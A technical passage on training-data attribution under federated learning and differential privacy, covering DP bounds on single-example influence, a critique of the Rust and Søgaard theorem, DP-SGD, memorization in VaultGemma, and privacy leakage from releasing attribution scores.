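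It is still true, more narrowly, that no hospital in the federation can by itself rank all the training records by their effect on a prediction. The doctor with the breast cancer patient cannot find out whether the 73% came mainly from records at another hospital, let alone which ones. This makes responsibility harder to assign. But the problem results from who has access to what, so the hospitals could reduce it by cooperating, possibly through protocols that compute scores without revealing the records.

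Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations based on input features or on circuits inside the network remain available. *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Lopez-Ramos, Leiser and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 37 studies that combined federated learning with some form of explanation. About 65% used methods that explain a model after training, such as relevance scores for input features or heatmaps over images. The rest trained models that people can understand directly, such as decision trees. The review lists no study that explained predictions by pointing to examples. This fits the claim that federated learning makes such explanations difficult, but it could also mean that few researchers had tried by April 2023, when the search ended.

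It is less clear how well the available explanations work. Only one of the 37 studies measured how federated training had affected them, and the reviewers mention preliminary evidence that explanations differ between federated and ordinary models. Combining explanations from several clients also tended to dilute patterns specific to one client, which someone looking for a faulty data source often needs. A heatmap might show that a model relies partly on the image noise of one type of scanner when classifying dental scans, but not which hospital's scans caused this.

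## Differential privacy as a limit on any one example's influence

Federated learning changes who can compute attribution scores, but one record can affect a federated model as much as a centrally trained one. Differential privacy limits that effect. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006 for computations on confidential data, and developers now also use it to train models on medical records and other sensitive text. Its definition is close to a limit on leave-one-out effects, so it conflicts with attribution more directly than federated learning does.

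### The definition

Because training is partly random, the same dataset can lead to many different models, each with some probability. Let M be a randomized training procedure, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one example added or removed. In the form given by Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

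Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

S can describe anything that someone might observe about the trained model, such as "it gives this patient a cancer risk above 50%". Suppose δ is zero, ε is 1, and this outcome has a 10% chance when the training data include a certain record. Removing the record can change that chance by a factor of at most e¹, or about 2.72, so the chance without it must lie between 3.7% and 27%.

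*SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) describes δ as the probability that the protection fails. Pure differential privacy sets δ to zero. Neural-network training usually relies on approximate differential privacy, with a tiny positive δ.

### From the definition to the leave-one-out effect

Let p be the probability of some outcome when training includes an example, and q its probability without the example. Under pure privacy, p ≤ e^ε q. The definition also applies to the opposite outcome, so 1 − q ≤ e^ε (1 − p). The gap between p and q is widest when both sides are equal, which happens at q = 1/(e^ε + 1) and p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Subtracting gives

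largest shift = (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

| ε | Largest shift in any probability | Highest possible chance of an outcome that is 1 in 10,000 without the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.7 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 7.4 in 10,000 |
| 8 | 0.999 | about 3,000 in 10,000 |

The middle column is also an upper limit on the leave-one-out effect. If the test loss always lies between 0 and 1, removing one example cannot change the average test loss over many training runs by more than the number in that column.

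Privacy and attribution therefore conflict more as ε gets smaller. At ε = 0.1, no single record can shift the chance of any outcome by more than five percentage points. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% by retraining, with a standard error half the size of the shift, would take about 800 runs with the record and 800 without it. At ε = 8, one record could in principle decide a prediction almost alone. Readers can thus infer very little about attribution from a statement that a model is "differentially private" unless it includes ε.

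The limit is tighter for rare outcomes, as the last column shows. At ε = 2, one record could shift the probability of a close decision by up to 76 percentage points but could make a one-in-a-million outcome only about seven times as likely. Reproducing a long passage verbatim is normally similarly rare, so a moderate ε can prevent it while still allowing single examples to influence ordinary predictions.

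These are upper limits, and the actual effects may be much smaller. Earlier sections showed that one example's effect on a large ordinary model is often too small to detect.

The limits apply to probabilities over many runs, as does the distributional view of influence that Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed. If influence is measured as the largest shift in any probability, differential privacy is exactly a limit on influence. It does not guarantee this for a single run replayed with the same random choices, where removing one example could still flip a close prediction. But a developer would have to save the random noise to replay a private run, and anyone who obtained the noise could subtract it.

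### How DP-SGD enforces the limit

The standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues proposed in 2016. It changes each step of gradient descent:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
2. Clip any gradient longer than a chosen length C, keeping its direction but shortening it to C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with a standard deviation of σC in each direction.
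4. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters.

A larger σ means more noise and a smaller ε. Every step uses some of the privacy budget, so ε grows during training, and software tracks the total.

At θ = 0, the gradients of the three toy examples are −1, −4 and −4. With C = 1, they all become −1. Clipping also changes where training ends, even with no noise. Example z3 can no longer pull θ upwards with a force greater than 1, so θ settles at 1.2 instead of 1.5, and the leave-one-out effects shrink:

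| Removed example | Effect in ordinary training | Effect with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| z1 = (1, 1) | +0.055 | +0.011 |
| z2 = (2, 2) | +1.0 | +0.48 |
| z3 = (1, 4) | −0.125 | −0.02 |

Clipping alone provides no privacy guarantee, because an observer could still calculate exactly what changed. The noise hides the change. With σ = 1, a learning rate of 0.25 and all three examples in the batch, the first step moves θ to 0.25 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.083. Leaving out z3 without changing the divisor lowers the average to 0.167, a shift of one standard deviation, so a single value of θ is weak evidence of whether the batch included z3.

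Clipping affects unusual examples most. Members of an underrepresented group tend to have a higher loss and therefore larger gradients, which give them more weight in ordinary training. Cresswell names the uneven clipping of these gradients as the main reason DP-SGD widens accuracy gaps between groups. The examples that lose the most influence are therefore often the ones attribution is most useful for finding: outliers, labeling errors and people whose data is unlike the rest.

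### Groups, people and hospitals

Many examples together can have far more influence than one. Under pure differential privacy, removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so removing k examples changes it by at most a factor of e^(kε). Fifty examples at ε = 0.1 have a joint limit of kε = 5, which allows a probability to shift by up to 0.987. At the same ε, the four young diabetic patients in Koh and Liang's hospital data would have a joint limit of 0.4, which allows a shift of at most 0.20. Attribution scores for large groups of similar examples can therefore reflect substantial effects in a private model even when no single example has one.

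The guarantee also depends on what counts as one example. If a patient has fifty records and the guarantee covers single records, the patient gets only the weak protection just described. Rust and Søgaard (2023) point out in *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* that a model could still learn a social security number that appears in many training examples.

User-level privacy instead treats everything a person contributed as one unit. That unit is harder to define when an example belongs to several people, such as an email's sender and recipients. *It's My Data Too* (2025) proposes a definition for such data that fixes in advance which examples belong to which people and protects all of a person's examples together.

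In federated learning, the corresponding unit is the client. Client-level privacy suits phones, because a keyboard model shouldn't depend much on any one phone among millions. It is far more restrictive for hospitals. If the guarantee covers whole hospitals at ε = 0.1, removing all 20,000 of one hospital's patients can change the probability of any outcome by at most 0.05. That would also leave little for client-level attribution to measure. In a federation of two hospitals, the model would have to be nearly the same without half of its data, so it could hardly learn anything. Hospitals are more likely to protect single records or patients, which still allows a whole hospital's contribution to be scored.

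### Rust and Søgaard's theorem

Hatherley and colleagues claim that differential privacy blocks attribution, based on a theorem by Rust and Søgaard. The theorem concerns what Rust and Søgaard call training data influence sparsity, which means that a prediction depends on a few examples that stand out from the rest.

Let p be the probability of an outcome after training on all the data, p₁ the probability without the most influential example, and p₂ the probability without some other example. A model is εᵢ-instance-interpretable if, for every other example,

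p − p₁ > e^(εᵢ) × (p − p₂)

So the top example's effect must be more than e^(εᵢ) times as large as any other's. This εᵢ is a margin and has nothing to do with the privacy limit ε. The theorem is that a model becomes less instance-interpretable as it becomes more private, and the reverse. The proof is short:

1. Privacy requires p ≤ e^ε p₁, so p/p₁ ≤ e^ε.
2. Interpretability requires p > e^(εᵢ)(p − p₂) + p₁.
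3. Dividing by p₁ gives p/p₁ > e^(εᵢ)(p − p₂)/p₁ + 1.
4. Combining this with step 1 gives e^ε > e^(εᵢ)(p − p₂)/p₁ + 1.

Rust and Søgaard conclude from the last line that ε has to rise when εᵢ rises.

The four steps are valid, but the conclusion follows only if p − p₂ and p₁ stay fixed. The difference p − p₂ is the other example's influence. If it shrinks, εᵢ can grow arbitrarily large while ε stays the same.

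A procedure that reads only one patient's record can be both differentially private and instance-interpretable. Suppose it outputs "yes" with probability 0.55 if the record is positive, 0.45 if it is negative, and 0.50 if it is missing. Adding or removing the record changes the probability of either answer by at most a factor of 0.50/0.45, so ε is about 0.11, which is strong privacy. Influence is also perfectly sparse, because only that record affects the output, so the procedure satisfies the definition of instance-interpretability for every possible margin.

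The same thing happens if the other records matter slightly. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.55 with all the data, 0.50 without the top record and 0.5499 without any one of the others. The top record's effect is 0.05 and each of the others' is 0.0001, a ratio of 500, so the margin reaches ln 500, or about 6.2. If removing another record lowered the probability to 0.525 instead, the ratio would be 2 and the margin only 0.7. In both cases ε is about 0.11. (The definition has to refer to one chosen outcome, here "yes". For "no", all the differences change sign, and the inequality cannot hold with the same margin.)

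Differential privacy limits how large an example's influence can be, but it does not require all examples to have similar influence. A procedure that uses only one patient's data refutes the theorem as stated, even though it is useless as a medical model.

Adding a minimum detectable effect repairs the theorem. Suppose an effect below 0.001 is indistinguishable from the variation between training runs, and p₁ is 0.5. The top example's effect can then be at most about 316 times this minimum at ε = 1, 48 times at ε = 0.1, and 5 times at ε = 0.01. As ε shrinks further, even the top example's effect becomes undetectable.

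Differential privacy also limits how much a useful model can learn from a few examples. Raising the probability of an answer from 10% to 90% cuts the combined probability of all other answers by a factor of nine. Under pure differential privacy at ε = 0.1, this takes at least 22 examples, because e^(0.1 × 22) is about 9. At ε = 0.01, it takes at least 220. An honest explanation of such an answer therefore could not consist of one or two training examples. This is probably close to what Rust and Søgaard had in mind, and a good reason to expect attribution by single examples to become less useful at small ε. The limit doesn't make attribution impossible, and at ε = 8 it rules out almost nothing.

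### Six privacy budgets

Rust and Søgaard also tested the relationship on XLM-R, a language model with about 277 million parameters trained on 100 languages. They fine-tuned it with ε set to 1, 3, 8, 15 and 30, and once without privacy. The two tasks were tagging parts of speech and judging how two sentences relate logically, with three possible answers. They trained on the same sentences in seven languages and tested on seven other languages.

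| ε | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.9% | 36.1% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 49.7% |
| 8 | 80.2% | 56.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 58.4% |
| 30 | 80.8% | 60.3% |
| No privacy | 82.7% | 67.8% |

On the sentence pairs, the model with the strictest privacy did barely better than guessing.

To measure sparsity, Rust and Søgaard computed TracIn scores from the last three checkpoints for 1,000 training examples. For each sentence, they measured how evenly the influence was spread over its seven translations, where 1 means perfectly evenly. Influence was most even in the most private models and in those trained without privacy, and less even in between. If the theorem were true as stated, the models trained without privacy should have had the least even influence. Rust and Søgaard describe the relationship as non-linear, but they still conclude that the results confirm the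 incompatibility. They seem to have measured something more complicated than the theorem describes.

The measure is part of the difficulty because it compares translations of one sentence only with each other, so it doesn't show whether a few examples stand out in the whole training set. It also depends on the scale of the scores, because it converts them into shares with an exponential function. Scores of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 would have an evenness of 99.9%, although the largest is a hundred times the smallest. Multiplying all three by a thousand would reduce the evenness to zero.

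TracIn multiplies its scores by the learning rate, and the selected runs without privacy used learning rates several times lower than the private ones. The runs without privacy had also fitted the sentence pairs well, with 90.5% accuracy on other translations of the training sentences, so their gradients were probably small. Either difference would make influence look more even without any change in how sparse it was.

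### Scoring from privately trained checkpoints

Differential privacy is immune to post-processing, which means that no further calculation on a private procedure's output can weaken the guarantee. Ferry and colleagues add the essential condition that the calculation must not use the private data again.

Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) point out in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* that data owners can use TracIn to score examples they already hold without further privacy loss for the other people in the training set. The test example must be public or also belong to the owner, so that the calculation uses no one else's record. A hospital can score its own records this way as often as it likes.

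The privacy guarantee has to cover every checkpoint used for attribution. The usual accounting for DP-SGD covers the whole sequence. Some newer analyses get a smaller ε for the same training by assuming that nobody sees the intermediate models, but Fu and colleagues note that these analyses don't apply to TracIn, which uses those models.

Other methods need more than the checkpoints:

| Method | Can an owner score their own example by post-processing alone? |
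|---|---|
| TracIn, with checkpoints | Yes |
| Second-order scoring during training | Yes, if the change between consecutive checkpoints replaces the batch's private gradients |
| Influence functions, SOURCE and TRAK | No, because the curvature or a similar matrix comes from everyone's data |
| Influence sketching | No, because the leverages depend on everyone's data |
| Representer points | Yes for the original last layer, but not if it has to be refitted to the training data |

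Fu and colleagues discuss the methods in the first three rows. The entries in the last two rows follow from what each method computes. Representer points have another difficulty because the theorem requires an exact stationary point, and noisy training rarely ends at one.

For the methods marked "no", the extra calculation uses the private data again, so it needs its own share of the privacy budget. Publishing a whole list of scores also needs its own share, even with TracIn, because the scores are computed from the private examples.

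Post-processing makes a score safe for the other data holders, but the score can still be inaccurate. DP-SGD used a clipped gradient for each example, whereas the standard TracIn formula uses the full one. At the first toy step, the formula gives z2 and z3 four times as much credit as z1, although clipping made all three contribute equally. Using the clipped gradient would correct this. Some of the change in test loss also comes from the noise and can't be attributed to any training example.

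Differential privacy doesn't limit the size of a TracIn score, which can be high even for an example the model never saw. In a model trained with ε = 0.1, one record might rank far above all others even though removing it would change no probability by more than 0.05. The ranking would still show which examples push the model in a similar direction to the test example, but it would be misleading as evidence that one record caused the prediction.

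### Comparing private and noiseless rankings

Fu and colleagues tested how much DP-SGD changes the rankings. They trained a small image network with about 600,000 parameters on CIFAR-10 at three noise levels. For a random sample of test images, they compared the 100 highest-scoring training images in the private model to the top 100 in a model trained without noise.

| Noise multiplier σ | ε | Overlap, TracIn | Overlap, second-order scores |
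|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

They interpret the results as a loss of performance due to privacy, even at very weak privacy settings. But they don't report the overlap between two noiseless models trained with different random seeds, so readers can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from privacy. Karthikeyan and Søgaard's retraining tests suggest that ordinary variation between runs could explain much of it, although those tests compared the top 100 images out of 1,000 rather than out of 50,000.

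The three rows also suggest that privacy was not the main cause. At ε = 68, the formal limit on a single example is meaningless, yet half of the top 100 already differed. Reducing ε to 4 lowered TracIn's overlap by only five percentage points and slightly raised that of the second-order scores. An overlap of about half is also far above the 0.2% expected by chance, so the private rankings evidently retained a good deal of information.

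The noiseless model also used clipping, so that both models could have the same training settings. This isolates the effect of the noise but doesn't measure any effect of clipping on the rankings. A fuller test would train several ordinary models, several with clipping, and several with both clipping and noise, then compare the overlap within each kind with the overlap between kinds.

Fu and colleagues also used self-influence to look for wrong labels. Private training reduced detection only slightly, and more noise made little further difference. But they trained the models on correct labels and changed 10% of the labels afterwards, so the wrong labels had no influence on the models. The test shows that a private model can still recognize labels that don't fit, which is useful for cleaning data, but not that the scores measure influence.

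In practice the wrong labels would be in the training data, and privacy might then help find them. A private model can't easily memorize single mistakes, so its loss on them stays high. In the toy model, clipping raises z3's squared gradient from 1.6 to 12 times that of z2, which makes the typing error much easier to spot.

### Privately trained language models

VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, was then the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that the model has 1 billion parameters and a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, not to documents, authors or facts.

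Each step of its training summed the clipped gradients of about 518,000 sequences and added noise. In any given direction, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the most that one sequence could contribute. That was enough to hide a single sequence, but the model could still learn patterns shared by thousands of them.

To test for memorization, Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each of about a million training data samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near-exact matches, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy produced some. Private training also made the model less capable. VaultGemma performs about as well as similar-sized models from five years earlier, and it correctly answered 11% of the questions in a trivia test, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B.

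Repeated text has weaker protection. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each copy separately, so seven copies of a sequence have a joint ε of 14, which is practically no limit.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi therefore tested VaultGemma on text that occurs at least five times in the Pile, a public collection used in place of Google's unpublished data. Given the first 50 tokens of each of about 14,500 passages, VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 exactly in 7.6% of cases. The figure was 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, a model of the same size, and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which is twice as large but had similar training data. In one case VaultGemma reproduced the second half of a long random-looking code, which it is very unlikely to have guessed. Some of these passages probably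 occur far more than five times on the web, so the result doesn't show how many copies VaultGemma needs to memorize a passage.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a larger model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, with differential privacy at ε = 8 and ε = 16. They used a sequence of 512 tokens as the unit of privacy. The guarantee covers only the roughly 20,000 Wikipedia articles used for fine-tuning. It does not limit the influence of the earlier training data, because GPT-J's original training was not private.

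The model wrote articles on AI topics newer than its original training data, and an automatic checker compared their claims with Wikipedia. This tested factual accuracy rather than memorization. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the claims were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, but private fine-tuning gave only 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. At the stricter setting, the model seems to have learned almost none of the new facts, so attribution would have little to trace back to the fine-tuning data.

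A further experiment shows that repetition doesn't guarantee influence. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 30 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and repeated some more often than others. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts even with 60. The group limit would have allowed 60 copies to have almost any effect, but the dataset was so small that the noise overwhelmed them.

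If a private model reproduces a passage, it is probably best to score all the training copies of that passage as a group. Removing one copy would change little, as in the toy model with two copies of z2, but removing all of them might stop the model from reproducing the passage.

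## What attribution scores reveal about private data

Attribution scores depend on private data, so anyone who can compute them still has to decide who may see them. Fu and colleagues warn that a score can reveal whether a person's record was in the training set and whether that record was unusual.

### Showing the records

The simplest way to explain a prediction is to show the training records that influenced it most. Suppose a doctor asks why a model predicts that a patient will be readmitted, and the system displays the records of five earlier patients. The doctor can now read those records and knows that the five patients were in the training set. Removing the names helps only a little, because a combination of age, diagnosis and length of stay may fit just one person.

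According to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), learning that someone was in a training set reveals a confidential fact if everyone in the set shares it, such as diabetes in a model trained only on diabetic patients, but reveals nothing if the set covers a whole population, as a national census does. The review also argues that an outsider who knows a few details about someone can rarely be sure that a matching record is that person's, since other people may share those details. That is less reassuring when the system displays whole records with a hundred or more details each.

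*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) measured how often explanations that list influential training records reveal who is in the training set. The experiments used 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, 2,000 census records labeled by income, and 2,000 records of diabetic hospital patients. The models were logistic regressions, which the researchers could retrain without each record in turn, so the scores were true leave-one-out effects. They counted how often the explanation of a prediction for a training record included that same record. When it does, anyone who already has the record and submits it learns for certain that it was in the training set.

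| Records shown per prediction | Dogs and fish | Census | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 10% | 33% |
| 5 | 24% | 21% | 63% |
| 10 | 28% | 28% | 75% |

This kind of exposure has no false positives, unlike ordinary membership inference, which sometimes guesses wrong. As training sets grew, the share of records exposed fell slowly, but the number exposed rose. Exposure also depends on the type of model. In *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models*, an earlier version of the study, Shokri, Strobel and Zick found that showing a single record exposed 90% of a support vector machine's training images.

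Unusual records were often the most exposed. When five records were shown, 84% of the bird pictures among the dogs and fish revealed themselves, compared with 24% of all pictures. In the hospital data, the records of all children under ten did, compared with 63% of all patients' records. (Koh and Liang's four young diabetic patients, whose scores stood out, came from the same hospital dataset.) In the census data, the share was 40% for Asians and Pacific Islanders and 21% overall.

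Belonging to a minority did not always raise the risk. In the census data, only 1% of people under 20 and 16% of Black people revealed themselves, both below the average. Almost nobody under 20 earned more than $50,000, so the model could predict their income from their age, and no single record affected it much. A record is probably most exposed when the model has few others to learn the same thing from, whatever the size of the group. Shokri and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and some groups were tiny. Children under ten made up 0.2% of the hospital data, or about four patients in each training set.

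Someone who can request many explanations can collect many records. Simulated attacks recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 dog and fish pictures, but only about 5% of the census records and 4% of the hospital records. A different approach recovered roughly 8% of the census records and 11% of the hospital records. The pictures were more exposed because the model described each one with 2,048 features, compared with 104 for a census record and 127 for a hospital record, and more features allow more different records to rank highest. In the census data, a few unusual records appeared repeatedly and displaced the rest. Over three quarters of the training records never appeared in the top five for any training record, including themselves.

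### What a bare number gives away

Attribution scores depend on other people's data, even when they are released without the records. In the toy model, z2 has a leave-one-out effect of +1.0. Without z3 in the training set, z1 and z2 would have agreed perfectly and z2's effect would have been zero. An owner of z2 who receives this score therefore learns that someone else contributed data that contradict theirs.

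A high score can also reveal that a record is rare, since near-duplicates lower each other's leave-one-out effects. If an insurer learned that one customer's record scored thirty times higher than anyone else's, it could guess, without seeing any records, that the hospital had very few similar patients.

There is less evidence that attribution scores alone leak private data. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Only one relied on the influence of training records, and its attacker needed access to the model and the training process, as a developer would have. Oksuz et al. conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe, and that average success rates can hide a much greater risk to outliers.

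In *Threshold KNN-Shapley*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether scores that data owners might receive reveal if a particular record was in the data. The scores value each record by its contribution to a nearest-neighbor classifier, which predicts from the most similar training records. Across nine datasets with eight settings each, the attack's AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, peaked at 0.77 and was below 0.65 in 64 of the 72 cases. This is a modest leak, but the researchers did not try to build the strongest possible attack.

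### One score for an owner, or all scores for an analyst

What needs protection depends on who receives the scores. Fu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of release:

| | One score to the record's owner | All scores to an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A patient learns what their record is worth on a data marketplace | An outside firm searches a hospital's training data for wrong labels |
| Needs protection | Everyone else's records | Every record, including those scored |
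| May depend freely on | The owner's own record | No single record |

An attribution score can reveal that a patient's record is rare. This is usually harmless if only the patient sees the score, but an analyst's list of scores reveals it to a stranger. A privacy guarantee for showing a score to the record's owner, such as the one for TracIn with privately trained checkpoints, therefore doesn't make it safe to publish the whole list.

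Owners can also pool their scores, and one person may submit several records to get several scores. A system that is safe when each owner sees only one score may leak private data when several are combined. If the prediction concerns another patient, that patient's record also needs protection, because the score depends on the gradient computed from it.

### Why noise drowns influence scores

Differential privacy can protect a score by adding noise to it. The noise has to hide the largest change that adding or removing one record could make, which is the score's sensitivity. A standard method, the Laplace mechanism, uses noise with

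standard deviation = √2 × sensitivity / ε

*f-INE* points out that researchers estimate influence on the actual training data, while differential privacy has to hold for any pair of neighboring datasets. Sensitivity therefore has to cover every possible dataset. A score that hardly ever changes in practice may still need a lot of noise because it could change greatly in some other dataset.

Influence functions have this problem because they divide by curvature. Fu and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and found that its curvature was between −0.01 and 0.01 in most directions. Dividing a gradient by 0.01 makes it 100 times as large, and dividing by values closer to zero enlarges it even more. When they scored 100 training images for one test image, most scores were around 0.00001, but a few were around 10, a million times as large.

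With a damping constant of λ, the inverse of the damped Hessian can multiply a gradient by at most 1/λ, provided the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction. λ is typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so this limit is between 10 and 1,000. Noise scaled to it would swamp most scores. A larger λ lowers the limit but removes more of the information that curvature provides, so the λ that gives the most useful scores is rarely the one needed for privacy. With the exact Hessian of a neural network, there may be no limit, because the loss can curve downwards. If the curvature in some direction is −0.01 and λ is 0.01, they cancel and the inverse doesn't exist.

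Developers can use clipping to limit how much one person's record can change another person's score. Fu and colleagues clip the gradients that go into a score, but the difficulty is easier to see if we clip the scores themselves. Suppose there are five scores, each meant for a different owner. Clipping a score at 0.3 keeps it between −0.3 and 0.3, so another person's record can change it by at most 0.6. Clipping at 50 allows a change of up to 100.

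| Record | Original score | Clipped at 0.3 | Clipped at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 5 | 0.3 | 5 |
| E | 50 | 0.3 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of the noise at ε = 8 | | 0.11 | 18 |
| Standard deviation of the noise at ε = 1 | | 0.85 | 141 |

At ε = 8, the tight limit preserves a rough difference between A and C. But it makes C, D and E identical, even though E was originally 167 times as large as C. Under the loose limit, E is still recognizable, but the noise hides the other four. At ε = 1, the noise is larger than every score under either limit. Fu and colleagues found much the same with real influence scores, whose estimated sensitivity exceeded the average score even with tight clipping.

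DP-SGD adds its noise once to the sum of a whole batch of gradients, but each released score needs noise of its own.

These limits may be too pessimistic for an owner who receives only their own score. What that score reveals about another person depends on how far that person's record can move it, which may be small even when the score is large. Rare records are again the exception, because one more similar record can change their scores substantially. If four similar children's records supply all the curvature in some direction, adding another such record would raise that curvature by about a quarter and lower the original four children's scores by about a fifth.

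### Data Shapley and the price of many questions

Data Shapley, which averages a record's effect over many subsets of the data, has high sensitivity for another reason. When a subset has only a few records, adding one more record can change the model's accuracy a lot. Clipping each change is not enough, because the same record appears in many subsets and its effects add up.

Fu and colleagues computed Data Shapley scores for a small network that recognizes digits, flipped one training label and computed the scores again. They compared the largest change in any score with the average size of a score, using five ways of sampling the subsets:

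| Sampling method | Largest change ÷ average score |
|---|---|
| Subsets of one fixed size | 1.009 |
| Random orderings of the data | 4.597 |
| Random orderings, stopped early | 4.699 |
| Subset sizes drawn evenly | 4.947 |
| Simple random subsets | over 100 |

At a ratio of 1, noise large enough to hide the flipped label would be about as large as a typical score. The true sensitivity could be higher, since another change to the data might have had a greater effect. But sampling error may explain part of these ratios, especially the one over 100, because simple random sampling converges slowly. The largest change may also have been in the flipped record's own score, which matters only if an analyst sees that score.

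Watson, Andreeva and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation*, proposed a private algorithm for cases where one record's effect has a natural limit. According to Fu and colleagues, it is only about as accurate as simple random sampling.

More computation can make data values estimated with differential privacy less accurate. *Data value estimation on private gradients* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies a method that trains a model k times, with the data in a new order each time, and averages how much each record's training step improves the model. Each repetition reuses the record's gradient, so keeping the same privacy guarantee requires noise with k times the variance. When the loss depends on the square of the parameters, as in the toy model, the variance of the error this noise causes in the loss grows with k². Averaging over k repetitions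 divides that variance by k, leaving it proportional to k, so going from 10 repetitions to 100 makes it about ten times as large.

In their experiments, the values were hardly better than random guesses. Zhou and colleagues fixed the growth by reusing earlier noisy gradients in later repetitions, which made the values more useful for finding wrong labels. The values may still differ from those computed without privacy, so the improvement is mainly in the ranking.

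Releasing many scores also requires more noise, because the privacy losses add up. If 10,000 separately computed scores have to share a total ε of 8, each gets 0.0008. For scores clipped at 0.3, the noise would then have a standard deviation of about 1,060. If the accounting allows a small δ, the noise can grow with the square root of the number of scores, but each of the 10,000 scores would still need about 100 times as much noise as a single score released alone. Giving each owner only their own score doesn't reduce the noise needed if the owners might pool their scores.

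### Nearest-neighbor scores

Fu and colleagues recommend designing scores that limit the effect of any one record, instead of adding noise to existing scores. Their main example is Wang and colleagues' method. In an ordinary nearest-neighbor classifier, the K most similar training records vote on the answer. Its Shapley values, known as KNN-Shapley, are quick to compute exactly. However, a new record close to the test example pushes another out of the top K and can change many scores at once. The sensitivity can be much larger than the scores.

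Threshold KNN-Shapley instead lets every record within a fixed distance of the test point vote, so no record can displace another. Each owner's score then depends on three counts of other people's records: how many there are, how many are within the distance, and how many of those have the correct label. Adding or removing one record changes each count by at most one.

Suppose 200 records are close to a test example and 150 of them have the correct label. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, noise with a standard deviation below 10 is enough to protect all three counts. This noise would typically move the 75% share with the correct label by about five percentage points. The system adds the noise once and computes every owner's score from the same noisy counts, so owners who pool their scores cannot weaken anyone else's privacy guarantee.

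Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in several datasets and used the private scores to find them. At ε = 0.1, the AUC was between 0.82 and 0.93 on three of the datasets, while adding noise directly to ordinary KNN-Shapley scores gave about 0.5. This shows that scores for single records can be useful even under a strict privacy limit.

But the scores explain a nearest-neighbor classifier, not the network that made the prediction. Developers can bring the two closer by using the network's last-layer features to compare records, but this still ignores how the network learned those features. If it learned them from private data, they need protection too. Noise also overwhelms the counts when a test example has only three or four neighbors, so predictions about unusual cases remain hard to explain. The method also requires a trusted server to hold everyone's data, and it does not protect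 the test examples.

### Public curvature, group totals and yes-or-no findings

Another option is to keep influence functions but estimate their curvature from public data. If the model was trained privately and the test example is public, an owner could then score their own record without using anyone else's record again. Fu and colleagues leave open whether this would be accurate enough, especially for outliers. A private dataset's four children would no longer stand out if the public data contained many young diabetic patients, and the scores would depend largely on the damping if it contained none. The method is less accurate where private and public data differ, which may be where an explanation is most needed.

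An analyst may need only the total score for a group of records. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records whose TracIn scores, computed from privately trained checkpoints for a public test example, average 0.2 after clipping at 0.3. Their total is 200, and adding or removing one record changes it by at most 0.3. At ε = 1, the noise added to the total has a standard deviation of only 0.42. The total shows that the hospital's data mattered, but an analyst can't use it to tell which records did, find a mislabeled record, or settle one patient's claim. Large positive and negative scores may also cancel in the total.

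Totals without noise are not safe, because subtracting two totals that differ by one person gives that person's score. Averages can leak in the same way. *Curation Leaks* (2026) examines scores used to select training data, including TRAK scores averaged over a private set of target examples. Many such averages together can reveal which examples the private set contained.

A yes-or-no answer discloses less than a total. An auditor who asks whether the hospital's total exceeds 100 would almost certainly get the right answer if the total were 200, but the wrong one about a third of the time if it were 100.1. The auditor also does not learn the size of the contribution, and each new question adds to the privacy loss. *FedAttr* (2026) applies this kind of test to whole clients to find those whose data carry a watermark, and proves a limit on how much information each release can leak.

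Questions about one person remain difficult to answer accurately under differential privacy. If a yes-or-no answer depends on a single record, no system with ε = 1 can be right more than 73% of the time both with and without that record.

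## Attribution carried out inside a federation

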